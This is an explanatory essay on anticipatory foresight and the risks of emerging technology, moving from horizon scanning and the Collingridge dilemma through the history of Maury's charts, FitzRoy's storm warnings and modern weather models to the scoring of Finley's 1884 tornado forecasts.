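# Anticipatory foresight and the risks of emerging technology

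## What foresight is and why new technologies are hard to foresee

Anticipatory foresight is the organised effort to notice possible dangers early, judge how serious they are and prepare before they arrive. Governments, companies, scientific bodies and international organisations apply it to wars, epidemics, environmental damage and emerging technologies. Emerging technologies are those whose capabilities and uses are still changing fast and whose effects are not yet well known. Foresight methods range from statistical estimates of probability to workshops on what the world might look like in 2050.

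Microplastics, tiny pieces of plastic from tyres, textiles and larger litter, are a good first example. Researchers reported small plastic particles in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. In 2009 a panel of scientists and conservationists included microplastics in a list of 15 little-known issues that could affect wildlife. Sutherland, Allison and colleagues then surveyed 12 conservation organisations, most of them British, about the list (*Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, 2012). The survey took place in 2010, according to *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024), and 77% of those who answered had not heard of microplastics as an issue. The sample was tiny, but most of these people were senior scientists or managers in conservation. A decade after the list appeared, *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues,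 2019) counted microplastics among five of its topics that had come to have widespread effects. *Twenty years of microplastics pollution research* (Thompson, Courtene-Jones and colleagues) reports evidence of harm at several levels of biological organisation.

### The terms, and one example

Practitioners do not agree on their vocabulary. Jemala (2010), in *Evolution of foresight in the global historical context*, found that experts could not agree on how foresight differs from forecasting, and the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) gives several definitions of foresight. An imagined case helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose a university group publishes a technique that lets a small laboratory build a microbe's genome in days, a task that used to take a specialist centre months. Most users will want it for vaccines or industrial enzymes, but somebody could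 also use it to do harm.

A **forecast** is a statement about a future event or quantity that people can later check, ideally with a probability attached. "There is a 60% chance that at least 50 laboratories will have published work using the technique by the end of 2030" is a forecast, because in January 2031 somebody can count the laboratories. A claim like "The technique will transform biology and carries grave dangers" is too vague to be a forecast, because no observation would settle it.

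A **horizon scan** is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet widely recognised. Scanners would treat the new technique as a weak signal, which is an early and ambiguous piece of evidence that something may be changing. Wintle and colleagues use an early scientific paper of this kind as their example of what a scan should pick up. Scanners would add the technique to a list, with a paragraph on why it might matter. Being listed does not guarantee that anything will happen, and people usually decide what to do about it later, with the help of other tools.

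A **scenario** is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, which planners use to test their plans, not as a prediction. In one scenario for the technique, set in 2031, companies sell it as a kit, a hospital reports an outbreak of a strain nobody can identify, and three agencies each assume another is in charge. Each added detail makes the scenario more useful as a rehearsal but less likely to come true exactly as written, so anyone who reads it as a forecast will misjudge it.

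A **warning** tells someone who can act that a particular harm may come, early enough for action to help. For example, an official might write to the ministry that suppliers of synthetic DNA are not screening orders, and ask for a rule before the kits go on sale. The warning may be based on a forecast, a scenario or a horizon scanner's hunch. Warnings are harder to judge than forecasts because people who heed a warning may prevent the harm.

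**Foresight** is the practice of exploring several possible futures to prepare for them, and forecasting is one part of it. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, defines it as "the systematic debate of complex futures" and insists that it is not prediction. She treats horizon scanning as its opening phase and scenarios as one of its methods, and reports that clients often confuse the three. Another definition, which Cuhls quotes from a European network's 2001 guide and the International Science Council attributes to the United Nations, adds that the process should be participatory and serve present decisions. For the laboratory technique, funders, safety officers, police and biologists would work through the signals, odds and scenarios together, then decide on funding conditions or screening rules.

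### Risk and uncertainty

A practitioner interviewed by the International Science Council said that risk analysts assess particular threats and prepare for their consequences, whereas foresight is a more open-ended study of how a whole system may evolve. An older distinction in economics helps to explain why both activities exist. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used *risk* for cases in which people can work out the odds, either from the rules of a game or from a long run of similar cases, and *uncertainty* for cases in which they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the maker adds the loss to the price. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such run of cases to consult.

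New technologies fall mostly under uncertainty, though seldom entirely. In the laboratory example, accidents on the premises, such as a spill or an infected technician, have happened before. A safety officer can therefore start from a base rate, which is how often such events happen in general, and then adjust it for evidence about the particular case. Deliberate misuse has no comparable starting point, because an analyst could count past misuses per published biological technique, or only per technique that makes work with microbes easier, and each choice would give a different number.

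According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, regulators have struggled most with harms that work through a newly identified mechanism, harms that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and harms from technologies that are diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. Misuse of an invention belongs to the second group. The article also describes how foresight can improve over time. When engineers change a complex system such as a nuclear reactor, they know little at first about how it might fail, but they gradually learn more by operating it, including from minor failures.

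Knight's distinction still allows a forecaster to put a number on a unique event. She can give serious misuse within ten years a 5% chance, and she can bet on it. But she doesn't have a long run of similar cases to show whether 5% is right. The number sums up her judgement, and the best available test is whether events she gave a 5% chance on other questions happened about one time in twenty. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and outcomes calibration. Good calibration on elections or commodity prices is a reason, though not a strong one, to trust her forecasts about microbes.

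### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting for better knowledge before acting makes a technology harder to control. Early on, people can change the technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harm, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

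Many effects of a technology appear only at scale, once firms have built it into products and people have rearranged their habits around it, so studying the prototype cannot reveal them all. As the technology spreads, it also creates owners, workers and customers who stand to lose if it is changed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds an asymmetry that makes this worse: the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to arrive late and spread across everyone. The car is the standard example, since manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

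Fisheries face a similar problem even without a new invention. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fish stock can bear. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, whose work the same article describes, argued that political pressure pushes officials to favour a larger catch while the evidence is uncertain.

The dilemma means that foresight is most useful while a technology is still easy to change, which is also when there is the least evidence. A ministry that waits for settled evidence will therefore act late, but if it responds to every early sign, it will often act unnecessarily. Repeating the exercise as the technology develops helps because each round has better evidence than the last, although there is also somewhat less room to change course each time.

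Collingridge's own answer was to rely less on predicting the future and more on making decisions corrigible, meaning that people can discover an error and reverse it without great difficulty. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer systems that still perform tolerably when someone has guessed wrong. For example, many small power stations leave more options than a few enormous ones tied to specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. In the laboratory example, a funder following his advice could attach a screening requirement to its first ten grants, see whether it helps, and drop it if it does not. Once a thousand laboratories have bought equipment that does no screening, introducing the requirement would mean refitting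 all of them.

The main objection to Collingridge is that a new technology need not bring new kinds of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that an unfamiliar factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and that chemists already know how to trace such materials through air and water. Regulators could therefore understand most of the pollution a technology would cause before it matured. The record of the past forty years also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge's dilemma. He regarded nuclear power as its strongest example, yet the article puts the toll of Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths. By comparison, it estimates that coal-fired electricity in the United States caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

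This is a good reply to anyone who thinks early control is hopeless, but a weaker one to the problem of timing. Engineers could build layers of protection into reactors and airliners because competent organisations ran a limited number of standardised or closely watched installations, and because almost everyone accepted the danger from early on, so the foresight had in effect already been done. Pollution control usually lagged behind the pollution and then caught up, which the article concedes is a success only where the environment can absorb the damage without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. A cheap technique that spreads to thousands of small laboratories lacks the concentrated operators of nuclear power, and if someone releases a dangerous organism, there is little chance of a second attempt at control.

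### How the practice spread

Modern organised foresight developed after 1945, and much of it began with war planning. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, and later at the Hudson Institute developed war games, simulations and scenarios for a possible nuclear conflict. RAND also produced the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In France, Gaston Berger promoted *la prospective*, a long-range study of the future. Jemala traces national foresight to China in 1949, where government and specialists worked together on a long-term strategy for science and technology, and lists Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Britain among the countries with decades of practice by 2010. Companies also adopted the methods. The most famous example is Shell, whose planner Pierre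 Wack later described how scenarios had prepared the firm for the 1973 oil crisis. Meanwhile, peace activists and researchers who disliked the strategists' science of prediction met in Oslo in 1967, and in 1973 they founded the World Futures Studies Federation to explore many futures, including desirable ones. The current disagreement over whether foresight includes forecasting comes in part from that split. More recently, the World Health Organization set up a foresight unit in 2020, the United Nations set up a Futures Lab network in 2023, and the UN Environment Programme published a global foresight report in July 2024.

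### From observation to action

Whatever they call the stages, people who want to use foresight to prevent harm have to get from a first observation to a changed decision, and then find out whether the decision was good. This process has seven steps.

| Step | What people do | The laboratory technique |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch for signals, routinely or in a horizon scan | A scanner reads the first paper |
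| Sort | Discard what is old, trivial or implausible and group the rest | Reviewers connect the paper with falling prices for synthetic DNA |
| Estimate | Put probabilities and sizes on what remains | Forecasters give odds on how many laboratories will use it by 2030 |
| Imagine alternatives | Build scenarios for what the estimates leave out | Planners rehearse the unexplained outbreak |
| Warn | Tell someone with the power to act, in time | An official writes to the ministry before kits go on sale |
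| Act | Change something, or name what would justify a change | The ministry makes suppliers screen their orders |
| Check | Compare events with the forecast, the warning and the action | In 2031 somebody counts the laboratories and reviews the rule |

In practice, foresight exercises skip steps and return to earlier ones. Cuhls describes a shorter cycle that European Union advisers adopted as a standard, with four phases: gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementing them. She says that most practical exercises still miss parts of this cycle, and that no evidence links using the model to successful foresight.

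The survey that found such ignorance of microplastics also asked about "artificial life", the design of microbial genomes that might have side effects in the wild. Although 77% of respondents had heard of the issue, none of their organisations was working on it, and only 8% of the organisations planned to. That may have been a sensible use of a conservation budget. But awareness does not lead to action by itself, so Sutherland and colleagues asked each organisation to name triggers, which are observations, fixed in advance, that would make it reconsider.

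Whether a trigger for reviewing a technology falls on the early or late side of Collingridge's dilemma depends on how it is worded. Britain's Joint Nature Conservation Committee would look again at artificial life once the organisms contributed noticeably to how ecosystems work, by which time they would be living outside the laboratory. Scottish Natural Heritage's trigger was evidence that the organisms *might* affect the long-term survival of species or ecosystems, which an experiment could supply before any release.

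Organisations neglect checking whether their forecasts were right more than any other step in foresight. In a review of 79 articles and reports on foresight and scanning, the International Science Council found only one study that had formally evaluated a horizon scan. Without such evaluations, nobody can tell how many warnings were false alarms, how many events were misses (events with no prior warning), or whether the forecasters showed skill, meaning that they did better than a simple rule such as the base rate. Checking is difficult partly because a new technology's worst outcomes are rare and may take decades to appear. Weather forecasts are easier to check because storms are frequent.

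## From sea charts to storm warnings

Weather forecasting grew out of an effort to shorten sea voyages. In 1842 Lieutenant Matthew Fontaine Maury took charge of the United States Navy's depot of charts and instruments. The depot had access to old logbooks in which officers had recorded the wind, weather and course of their ships each day. Maury thought that combining many logs from the same waters would show which winds a ship could usually expect there at a given time of year.

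### Maury's charts

The U.S. Naval Institute describes how Maury planned routes. He divided the ocean into squares of five degrees of latitude by five of longitude. For each square and each month, he tabulated how often the wind had blown from each direction, and how hard. He then combined these tables with what sailors knew about how fast a ship moved at different angles to the wind. In a fresh breeze, a large wooden ship made about 7.5 knots with the wind behind it and to one side, but only about 6.1 knots when it sailed as nearly into the wind as it could. He could then estimate how long a ship would need to cross each square and pick the route with the shortest total time.

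The first sheets of the *Wind and Current Charts* appeared in 1847 and covered the North Atlantic down to the equator. Ships from New York to Brazil, California or China used to sail far out towards the Cape Verde Islands, cross the equator near 20° west and then sail back west to the Brazilian coast. According to the charts, there was enough wind for a much more direct track that crossed near 30° west. A Captain Jackson tried it and reached Rio de Janeiro in February 1848 after 38 days at sea, compared with an average of about 55.

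Merchant captains had ignored an appeal for information in 1842, so Maury now offered them free charts in exchange for their logs. His *Sailing Directions* include a long log form for warships and a shorter one for merchant ships, which contained the minimum a captain had to record to receive the charts (Maury, in *Explanations and Sailing Directions to Accompany the Wind and Current Charts*, 1858 edition). Captains who accepted were expected to keep sending logs for as long as the charts needed improving, so each set Maury gave away brought in observations for the next edition.

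Pooling only works if everyone records the same thing in the same way, and that took a lot of explanation. The form asked for the prevailing wind over the previous eight hours. A French naval officer who was translating the instructions asked what to write after an hour of calm, six hours of north wind and another hour of calm. Maury's answer was north wind. He also had to rule that "calm" included any breeze too light to move a ship faster than two knots. Some inconsistencies remained. In *The US Maury Collection Metadata 1796-1861*, Wallbrink, Koek and Brandsma (2009) found from the surviving logs that many captains began their day at noon, so they entered Monday afternoon's events under Tuesday.

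The averages themselves were also flawed, as Burton (1989) points out in *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*. A ship in light winds stayed in a square for days and made many observations, while a ship in strong winds soon left it. The charts therefore made the sea look somewhat calmer than it was.

### How much time the charts saved

People have claimed large savings for Maury's charts. Rodrigue's map *Impacts of Maury's Navigation Charts on Sailing Time, 1850s* puts the passage from New York to San Francisco at 180 days before the charts and 133 after. The accompanying web page of the same title, from The Geography of Transport Systems, adds that the charts cut 32 days from the voyage between New York and Rio without any technical improvement to the ship. But 32 days is the difference between the average passage of 55 days and the *Phantom*'s record run of 23 days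 in January 1853. Comparing an ordinary voyage with a record one exaggerates the value of the charts. Jackson's saving of 17 days is a fairer measure, although it comes from a single voyage.

Ships were also getting faster. The U.S. Naval Institute concedes that much of the improvement came from clippers, which had sharper hulls and more sail, and from the gold rushes in California and Australia, which encouraged owners to build for speed. The best statistics on this concern another route. Hatton (2024), in *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85*, analysed 311 emigrant voyages from Britain to Adelaide, from a period when the passage shortened by 25 days. Clipper design shortened the voyage by about eight days. Hatton then studied the tracks of 290 voyages to Melbourne and found that clippers were faster on any given track and could also take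 better advantage of a shorter, stormier route through the far south, where smaller ships sometimes lost masts and sails.

Better ships and better routes therefore helped each other, and the gain cannot be divided neatly between them. Better ships must account for some of the 47 days saved on the way to San Francisco. On the Australian run, the most influential advocate of the southern route was John Towson of Liverpool, not Maury. But Jackson's voyage took place before the gold rush, which suggests that the charts alone saved a good deal of time.

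Maury next tried to persuade other countries to keep the same log. Delegates from ten nations met in Brussels from 23 August to 8 September 1853 and agreed on a standard form and on how and when to make observations. The Met Office's *Maury North Atlantic* calls this probably the first international agreement to share data. The British delegates had orders not to commit their government to any expenditure, but Britain set up a Meteorological Department within the Board of Trade the following year. When the House of Commons discussed the department's budget, one member said he hoped Londoners might some day know the weather 24 hours beforehand, and the official record of the debate notes laughter.

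### FitzRoy's warnings

Robert FitzRoy, the head of the new department, had commanded HMS *Beagle* on the voyage that carried Charles Darwin around the world. He had also nearly lost the ship in a storm off South America, and blamed himself for misusing the barometer. His first task was to gather logs and compile statistics like Maury's. A captain could learn from such statistics that gales were common in the Irish Sea in October, but not whether one would arrive that night. To forecast a particular storm, somebody had to know the weather in many places at the same moment, and know it before the storm had passed.

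The logs reached FitzRoy weeks or months late, but he used them to draw maps of past weather over the sea. He concluded from the maps that weather systems travelled, so a falling barometer in one place could signal a storm in another. The electric telegraph could carry reports quickly enough to give warning. Urbain Le Verrier had already built a telegraph network for weather reports in France after a storm wrecked a French warship in the Black Sea, though he did not try to predict anything. In the Netherlands, Christoph Buys Ballot began a small warning service with four stations in 1860.

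Between 1855 and 1860, 7,402 ships were wrecked off the British coasts, with the loss of 7,201 lives, according to Moore's *The birth of the weather forecast*. In late October 1859 a storm drove the *Royal Charter*, a modern iron ship returning from Australia, onto the rocks of Anglesey. Only 39 of the 483 people on board survived. Guinness World Records' *The deadly storm that inspired the first weather forecast* (2025) puts the night's total at 133 ships and about 800 deaths. FitzRoy studied the storm closely and argued that a warning system could have prevented the disaster. He also noted that a smaller American sailing ship nearby had come through almost undamaged because its master followed Maury's rules for handling a ship in a storm.

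Accounts disagree about when the warnings started. WeatherOnline gives June 1860, Moore gives 1860, and Aberystwyth University's *Royal Charter storm of 1859* (2023) says the government approved the system in December 1859. Burton, who worked from the official papers, cites a minute of 6 June 1860 in which the President of the Board of Trade authorised the service, so 1860 is the date of the authorisation. Telegraph reports began to reach London that September, and FitzRoy sent his first warning on 6 February 1861. The Met Office, the successor to his department, gives 5 February, but Guinness World Records' *First regular weather forecast* agrees with Burton and quotes the message.

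That first message warned Aberdeen, Hull, Yarmouth and Dover of a gale from the south-west and then the north. The storm came and did most damage between Newcastle and Whitby, where 135 vessels were lost, according to contemporary reports. FitzRoy claimed that a fleet at Shields, on the Tyne, had ignored his warning, but Guinness World Records says the warning system did not yet cover that stretch of coast.

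When a port received a telegram, the men on duty hoisted large canvas shapes up a mast. A cone meant a gale from the north or the south, depending on which way it pointed, and a drum meant gales from several directions in succession. The shapes looked the same from every side, so crews both at sea and in harbour could read them.

FitzRoy went further on 1 August 1861, when *The Times* printed the first public weather forecast. It covered two days and gave the expected wind with a word or two about the weather. He had permission to warn ships of storms but not to issue forecasts to the public, and he defended the forecasts as a by-product that added nothing to the cost. He preferred the new word "forecast" because "prediction" sounded too unscientific to him, according to the Met Office's *Anniversary of the death of FitzRoy*. The forecasts were popular. Racegoers consulted them before the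 Derby, and Queen Victoria sent to ask about the weather before crossing to the Isle of Wight.

### The attack on the forecasts

The scientists mainly complained that FitzRoy could not explain why his methods should work. He relied on a theory by the German meteorologist Heinrich Dove. In Dove's theory, a warm, damp current of air from the south-west met a cold, dry one from the north-east, storms formed as eddies between them, and everything drifted eastwards. FitzRoy's staff compared the incoming reports with this theory and sent out forecasts within an hour, usually without drawing a map. Others had more practical objections. Politicians disliked the telegraph bills, and some fishermen resented losing a day's catch to a false alarm. The *Cork Examiner* complained that a gale warning had arrived twelve hours after the gale ended. Even Maury appeared to reject the forecasts in two magazine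 articles.

FitzRoy answered that he was offering an opinion based on observation and calculation, not a prophecy, and that seafarers found it useful. Most people who used the warnings agreed with him. He suspected some critics of having other motives. Shipowners lost money when captains stayed in port, and a member of Parliament who attacked him collected harbour dues in the Isles of Scilly, where fewer ships now arrived in distress. FitzRoy was exhausted, short of money, going deaf and prone to depression, and on 30 April 1865 he killed himself.

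The government then asked a committee of three, led by the scientist and statistician Francis Galton, to examine the department. The committee reported in April 1866 that the daily forecasts were worthless, but that the storm warnings were accurate enough about the wind's force "to be of some use", though not about its direction. Burton's account shows that Galton wanted to end the daily forecasts but continue the storm warnings, once somebody had properly defined and tested the principles behind them. A briefer history by the Met Office says instead that the committee wanted all forecasting to end.

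In one argument, Galton listed the rules he thought the forecasters used and supposed that a forecast depended on three of them, each right 80% of the time. The chance that all three were right was then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, hardly better than tossing a coin. This holds if the forecast needs every rule to be right. But a falling barometer, a shift of wind and a rise in temperature may each be separate evidence of the same approaching storm, so agreement between them strengthens the forecast. If a gale and no gale are equally likely beforehand, and three independent signs that are each right 80% of the time all point to a gale, the chance of a gale is 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but Galton was still wrong to calculate that combining them makes a forecast less reliable.

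Galton also counted successes harshly. If FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine observers and only one recorded a gale, Galton counted one success and eight failures. Burton recounted by sea area, as modern forecasters do, so a gale anywhere in the area made the warning correct.

| Warnings | Correct, counted by station as Galton did | Correct, counted by sea area as Burton did |
|---|---|---|
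| Three days in 1863 | 84 of 193 (44%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| All of December 1863 | 236 of 387 (61%) | 68 of 76 (90%) |

Burton's figures are more favourable to FitzRoy, but they do not show that he had skill. Each warning stood for 72 hours and gales are common around Britain in December, so someone who hoisted the drum every day that month would often have been right. Neither count includes the gales that FitzRoy missed. Both counts also used observers on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea, so they understate his success rate.

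The critics' case against the quality of the observations was stronger than they seem to have known. Robert Scott, who ran the office after 1867, visited the reporting stations and found thermometers coated in dust or kept under the roofs of railway stations, and clerks who said nobody had taught them to observe. FitzRoy had built a national service on these reports and had checked its results unsystematically, partly from newspaper cuttings.

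### Why the warnings came back

The last public forecast appeared on 28 May 1866. The storm warnings stopped on 7 December, against Galton's advice, because the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, was taking over supervision of the office and did not want to be responsible for them. Ports had eight days' notice. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce, the town council of Leith and several scientists protested. Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, pointed out that sailors in iron ships already corrected their compasses by rules that nobody fully understood. He argued that a science of prediction progresses best when people keep comparing its predictions with what happens.

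In May 1867 a large deputation called on the President of the Board of Trade, who told the new supervising committee that it would lose its grant unless it issued storm warnings. The committee gave way gradually. The warning service resumed at the end of December 1867, but it was more cautious than FitzRoy's. It told ports when a storm was already blowing elsewhere on the coast and left captains to draw their own conclusions. Public forecasts did not return until April 1879.

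The public was right to want the warnings back. A gale warning can be worth having even when it is often wrong, because losing a day in harbour is much less serious than losing a ship and its crew. That reasoning does not justify an equally unreliable forecast of showers for readers of *The Times*. Galton's committee saw this difference, but the Royal Society's leaders, who were worried about their scientific reputation, gave it too little weight.

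### How forecasts became reliable

The office began printing weather charts in 1872, but for decades afterwards forecasters still had to judge by eye and experience how the patterns on a chart would move. The modern method treats the problem as one of physics. Air obeys known laws of motion, mass, heat and moisture. Anyone who knows the state of the atmosphere now can use those laws to calculate how fast each quantity is changing, and from that its value a few minutes later:

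new value ≈ present value + (rate of change × length of the step)

The calculation then starts again from the new values. A forecasting model does this for temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at millions of points around the globe, moving forward minutes at a time until it has a forecast for next week. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method by hand and published the result in 1922. His pressure changes were far too large, mainly because small imbalances in his starting data swamped the real signal. A team in the United States made the first successful computer forecasts in 1950, and the Met Office marked its first with a souvenir edition of its daily report in November 1965.

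A weather model needs a starting value at every point, including those without observations. Forecasting centres therefore use the model's previous short forecast as a first guess and correct it with new readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. They repeat this several times a day.

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered why weather forecasts could not be extended indefinitely. In the early 1960s he restarted a simple computer model of the weather using numbers rounded to three decimal places. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away until the two had nothing in common, because the small rounding errors had doubled repeatedly. If an error in pressure of half a millibar doubles every two days, it reaches 16 millibars after ten days, about the difference between fair weather and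 a storm. Halving the initial error would give forecasters only two more days.

Lorenz later gave a reason to think that these gains have a limit. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and soon spread to them. Each improvement in the detail of the observations therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added eight days, the second four, the third two and so on, the total would never reach sixteen. These figures are illustrative, but meteorologists commonly put the real limit for day-to-day weather at roughly two weeks.

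Since the early 1990s the main forecasting centres have dealt with this uncertainty by running the model many times, in a set called an ensemble, from slightly different starting points that are all consistent with the observations. If 15 of 50 runs produce a gale in the Irish Sea on Thursday, the forecaster can start from a probability of 30%. The earlier the runs diverge, the less predictable the weather is, so the ensemble also shows how much to trust the forecast on a particular day. The runs can all share the same fault, however, so forecasters have to check how well calibrated the probabilities are and correct them where calibration is poor.

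Weather forecasts have improved slowly and steadily. As a rule of thumb, they have gained about one day of useful range per decade since the 1980s, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few ships and little land, used to be clearly worse than those for the northern. They largely caught up once forecasters learned to make full use of satellite data.

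Since about 2022, machine-learned models have competed with physical ones. Developers train a neural network on several decades of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. Each prediction is then fed back into the network to forecast further ahead. The best of these models match or beat leading physical models on many standard measures, and they produce a forecast in minutes with far less computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into daily operation in 2025 alongside its physical model. Machine-learned models still rely on physical ones, however. Their training data came from combining observations with a physical model, and most still get their starting values the same way. They have also tended to underestimate the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and they are hard to test on extremes that have no precedent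 in the record.

### Four conditions for success

The first of four conditions behind this success was **dense observation**. Maury's captains supplied enough observations to describe the usual winds, but FitzRoy tried to follow individual storms with about twenty coastal stations and five reports a day from the continent. Many storms reach Britain from the Atlantic, where he had no stations. The later improvement in the southern hemisphere shows how much difference observation makes even when the theory stays the same.

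Forecasters also needed a **tested theory**, one that had been checked against events and that they could use to predict what would happen in conditions slightly different from the past. This was the weakest part of FitzRoy's work. Yet his warnings were useful before anybody could explain storms properly, and neural networks now forecast well without anyone writing the equations into them. A good theory may therefore be less essential than Galton's generation believed, as long as forecasters have a long record of similar cases to learn from. Without such a record, they have to rely mostly on theory.

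That record exists because there is new weather every day over the whole globe, and most of it resembles past weather. A forecasting centre can test a change to its model on thousands of past days before adopting it.

Quick feedback matters as much as repetition. A forecaster who predicts a gale for Thursday knows by Friday whether it came, and can correct a bad habit within weeks. FitzRoy also got quick feedback but used it poorly, because he and his critics never agreed on what counted as a correct warning. Forecasting a gale also has no effect on whether it comes.

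Emerging technologies, including advanced AI, only partly meet these conditions. A year of daily gale forecasts gives a forecaster several hundred results to learn from, but the 5% forecast about the laboratory technique may take ten years to produce one.

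## Scoring warnings of rare events

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, began to forecast tornadoes. A tornado is rare in any one district on any one day, and Finley's results started an argument about how to score warnings of rare events. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) covers ten years of that argument. Several of the scores it produced are still in use, often under the names of people who later reinvented them.

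### Finley's tornado forecasts

Finley forecast tornadoes for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day he studied the latest weather map and stated for each district whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A favourable forecast counted as correct if somebody reported a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly inside the district during that time. By the end of May he had made 2,803 forecasts.

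| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published his success rates that July. Over the whole period he was right (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% of the time. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions and been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Such a forecaster would have made only 51 mistakes to Finley's 95, but would never have warned anybody. The percentage is misleading because a correct "no tornado", which is nearly always easy, counts as much as a correct "tornado", which is hard.

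Finley did know something about tornadoes. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases in his table, a base rate of 1.8%. They followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, about 15 times the base rate, and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen later presented the results this way, and doubted that any single number could express the value of a forecast.

Even simple ratios from this table are easy to misread. Of the 100 tornado warnings, 28 were hits and 72 were false alarms, so the odds of a tornado after a warning were 28 to 72. Without a warning, the odds were 23 to 2,680. The first odds are about 45 times the second. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, misreads this ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado warning would be a hit and not a false alarm.

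### Gilbert's score and Peirce's score

Gilbert wanted to ignore the easy cases and to remove the hits that Finley would have got by luck. Someone who scattered 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, could expect this many hits:

(100 × 51) ÷ 2,803 = 1.82

There were 28 + 72 + 23 = 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. Gilbert took the lucky hits away from the 28 and from the 123:

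Gilbert's score = (28 − 1.82) ÷ (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Somebody who always says "no tornado" scores 0, and so does somebody who always says "tornado".

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure that November in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest, and he asked what fraction would produce Finley's results. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and never raises a false alarm. The guesser says "tornado" equally often whether or not one is coming, so he adds the same amount to the hit rate (the share of tornadoes forecast) as to the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet occasions with a warning). Subtracting one rate from the other therefore cancels the guesser out and leaves the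 infallible forecaster's share:

Peirce's score = 28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

A forecaster who always gives the same forecast also scores 0 on Peirce's measure. But Finley scores more than twice as high on it as on Gilbert's, because it gives false alarms much less weight. Gilbert counted a false alarm as heavily as a miss. Peirce divided the misses by the 51 tornadoes and the false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without one, so one miss lowers the score as much as 54 false alarms.

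If Finley had issued another 100 warnings and caught only five more tornadoes, he would have had 33 hits, 167 false alarms and 18 misses. Peirce's score would rise to 0.586, while Gilbert's would fall to 0.137. A forecaster judged by Peirce's score should warn whenever a tornado is more likely than usual, even if it is still very unlikely. One judged by Gilbert's score should warn only when the probability is higher. Which score is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that varies with the danger and with what people can do about it.

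Both scores also depend on how one counts the events. H. Allen Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), objected that a tornado five miles outside a district Finley had warned counted against him twice, as a false alarm in that district and a miss in the next. For June 1885 Hazen counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. Dividing the hits by the total of all three, as Gilbert had done before he corrected for luck, gives a success rate of 15%. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and got 49%. His weights were arbitrary, but so were the district boundaries. He also pointed out that some tornadoes went unreported, which would make some of Finley's false alarms hits and some of his correct "no tornado" forecasts misses.

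Hazen also complained about the base rate. An average of 1.8% doesn't show that some districts had one tornado a year and others had thirty or more, or that most tornadoes came on perhaps 50 dangerous days. Somebody with a calendar and a list of the worst districts could have beaten chance without knowing any meteorology, so a strict test of Finley's skill would compare him with that person.

### Why the Army stopped the forecasts

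Finley's predictions did not reach the public after 1886 because the Signal Corps banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts, according to Corfidi's *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (1999). The Army's report for 1887 explained that the harm done by a prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself". Accounts disagree about who was responsible. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* says that General William B. Hazen ended the forecasts, while Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados* attributes that sentence to Adolphus Greely, in a report to Congress.

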